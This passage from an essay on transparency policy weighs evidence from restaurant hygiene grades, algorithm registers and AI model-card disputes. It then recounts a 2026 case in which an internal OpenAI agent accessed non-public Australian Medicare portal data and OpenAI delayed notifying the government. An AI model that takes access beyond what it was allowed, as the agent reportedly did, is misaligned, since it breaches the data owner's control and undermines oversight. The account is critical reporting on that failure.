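The last result, a drop in illness, influenced both policy and research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the drop in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant, but it held up restaurant grades as a model of good disclosure.

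When Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009, the result no longer held. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards existed, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. Ho and colleagues also found nearly the same "effect" when the original method was applied to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

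Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found a clear decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began years before the first card, so the 20% figure is now poor evidence that disclosure works.

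Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two results, and the change in revenue still suggests that diners paid attention. The rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret, because inspectors might have become more generous. Jin and Leslie had recognised this possibility and used the hospital data to argue against it. Without that data, more generous scoring may explain some of the rise.

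There is some evidence of such generosity elsewhere. Research by Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded at Harvard.

Even so, the cards had an advantage that transparency pages lack, because inspectors set the grades. If restaurants had graded themselves, most would presumably have chosen an A. The company behind the example page writes its own claims and decides which ones to include, so even on the most favourable reading, we can infer little about an unchecked page from the Los Angeles evidence.

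### When disclosure is voluntary

Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants choose whether to display their card, and hygiene improved there almost as much as where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon, so this is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure is enough.

Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades for restaurant inspections in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, but the best of the A restaurants also disclosed less often than weaker A restaurants. The researchers think the best restaurants may have withheld their grades to show that they didn't need them.

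A well-known AI company might think its reputation makes a detailed page unnecessary. The lack of one is therefore not always a sign of poor practice, but customers cannot easily tell whether a company is relying on its reputation or hiding something.

### Putting information where people decide

Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure generally works only when the information becomes part of how people ordinarily make decisions. It has to help them achieve something they want, be available when and where they make the decision, and be easy to understand. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions for someone choosing where to have lunch.

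Placement and format can matter a good deal. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment that added San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores to Yelp, a review site. The scores reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. When Yelp also showed an explicit alert for restaurants with poor conditions, intended purchases fell by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

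The email company could apply this by showing the main facts, such as "reads the whole mailbox" and "keeps prompts for 30 days", beside the switch that turns the assistant on. Administrators would then see them without having to visit the trust centre. It would also help if competing products used the same headings, since a buyer can hardly compare "30 days" with "as long as necessary".

Better presentation can't solve every problem. Fung and colleagues also studied American laws that required hospitals to disclose medical errors. These laws had achieved little by 2004. Few patients looked at the reports, and many had little choice of hospital. The laws were also hard to enforce, because errors often happen with few people present and even the doctors may not notice them. Claim 7 has a similar problem, since an engineer may be alone when she opens a stored conversation.

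Weil and colleagues advise governments to use other tools when there is no agreed measure, the risk is hard to communicate, or no agency has the capacity to oversee disclosure. If an outcome is unacceptable, as in their example of mercury in food, a ban may work better than a label. By the same reasoning, a regulator that considers a certain use of employees' mail unacceptable should prohibit it instead of asking companies to describe it.

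### Government algorithm registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022. The entries resemble short transparency pages and describe, for example, an algorithm's purpose, the data it uses and how people supervise it.

The Netherlands Court of Audit checked how complete the national register was by asking government organisations directly about their AI systems. *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024) reports that 70 organisations disclosed 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. A reader could not have discovered this from the register alone, because it doesn't show which systems are missing. Registration was not yet a legal duty, so the low figure is evidence of how well a largely voluntary system worked rather than of widespread lawbreaking.

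In February 2024, the UK made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template first published in 2021, mandatory for central government departments. That November, the Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since the standard became mandatory. The government published a batch of records the following month. By January 2025, there were 33 records, which the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised as too few in a report that March.

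Outside pressure had modest success in the British case. Journalists could report the failure because they could compare a public rule with a public list. The Guardian's report probably hastened the December records, although departments may already have been preparing some of them. But neither the rule nor the list ensured that departments registered everything they used.

There is little good evidence on who consults these registers. Cath and Jansen, in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), argue that the early municipal registers could make a city's AI look well governed while avoiding the question of whether the city should use a system at all. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* draws on its researchers' difficulties in describing public-sector systems and proposes writing accounts that are relevant and useful to different groups. A benefits claimant, for example, may want to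 know how to challenge a decision, which a technical description of the algorithm may not explain.

### What outsiders got AI companies to correct

Outsiders have had some success in getting AI companies to publish documents they had promised. Google had committed to publishing safety information about its major models, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Reporters and AI policy researchers pointed this out. Google published a model card about three weeks after the release, and critics then complained that it had too little detail. Google had described the early release as experimental and said that documentation would follow, so the criticism may have affected the timing more than the decision to publish.

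xAI took longer. In February 2025, it published a draft of its safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project noticed in May that the deadline had passed. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. xAI published both the framework and a model card for Grok 4 in August. Nobody outside xAI can say how much the criticism contributed.

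In other cases, criticism didn't change what the company did. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, it said the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. Critics disagreed, but OpenAI didn't publish a separate card. Mowshowitz, a blogger, criticised OpenAI's evaluator agreements for falling short of Altman's pledge, but he had no power to make the company honour it.

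A missing document is the easiest kind of failure to prove, because anyone can see that it isn't there. The company can also fix it quickly by publishing something, and it decides how much to include. If the email company keeps prompts for 90 days instead of 30, outsiders have to discover this before they can complain, and the company has to change its systems to correct it.

Unlike journalists, customers can pressure a company by refusing to buy. Some public agencies that used the GovAI FactSheets, for instance, made more progress by discussing an imperfect answer with the vendor. These conversations usually stay private, so public cases may understate how often disclosure leads to small corrections.

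### The Medicare portal

An Australian case from 2026 shows what a body with the power to hold companies to account can add to publication. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

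| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who made it happen |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident internally | OpenAI, through a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI notified Services Australia by email | OpenAI |
| Late September | The public learned of the incident | The Australian prime minister |
| 6 October | OpenAI explained the delay and apologised in person | A parliamentary committee |
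| 23 November | The public could read almost 100 pages of emails and texts | A minister, at a senator's request |

OpenAI therefore notified the agency at least 29 days after finding the incident and 83 days after the breach itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies did not hear about the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

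At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He conceded that this was wrong and that OpenAI should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

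The hearing met most of Bovens's definition of accountability, because OpenAI had to justify its conduct to people who could question it and pass judgement. It also obtained some commitments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, to review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and to monitor the training of new models more closely.

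OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the Australian committee, which had little practical means of compelling someone who lives in the United States. By 1 December, the government had set up a taskforce and begun a rapid review. It was also considering AI safety legislation for 2027 and examining whether the breach had violated Australian law. These steps could lead to serious consequences, but none had yet led to a reported penalty for OpenAI.

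The documents that the senator requested using Parliament's powers also revealed delays on the government's side. They show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so the prospect of publicity put pressure on the government as well as on the company.

A transparency page probably would not have changed the outcome. The agent was an internal system without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a page about a product such as ChatGPT would not have covered it. The important disclosure was a message to the organisation whose data was involved. Parliament could demand an explanation only because OpenAI had looked for the incident and reported it.

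OpenAI faced a hearing after it reported the breach, while a company that had said nothing might have faced no questions, which gives companies a reason not to disclose. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. Penalties for concealment could make silence riskier, but the rule would still depend on companies looking for incidents unless it also required them to monitor their systems.

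### When a page makes readers less careful

Publishing a page could even reduce scrutiny if readers treat its existence as evidence of good practice, as many people do with privacy policies. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects about them confidential. A company with such a policy can still share data, and the policy may state that it does.

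*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides more indirect evidence. In its experiment, participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could hide it. Participants allowed for the bias, but not enough, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

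A transparency page differs from the disclosure in this experiment because it describes a product instead of warning readers about a conflict of interest, and because business buyers can ask questions or hire an expert. The experiment therefore gives reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't estimate how often AI buyers are misled. Chio's remark that buyers tend to stop asking questions once they have a SOC 2 report also supports taking the risk seriously, although it is a practitioner's impression and not a measurement.

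Weil and colleagues warn that incomplete or outdated information can mislead consumers and create new risks. Outdated pages are especially dangerous. For example, an administrator who relies on last year's version of claim 3 may let the assistant into a confidential mailbox after an update has widened its access. She might have checked the permissions herself if there had been no page.

The email company could test whether its page has this effect by showing it to a random half of its prospective customers before their security reviews, then comparing how often the two halves check the permissions and ask for evidence. If customers who had read the page were less likely to notice a permission that contradicted claim 5, the page would be making them less careful. Fewer questions alone would not be enough to show harm, because the page may have answered some of them.
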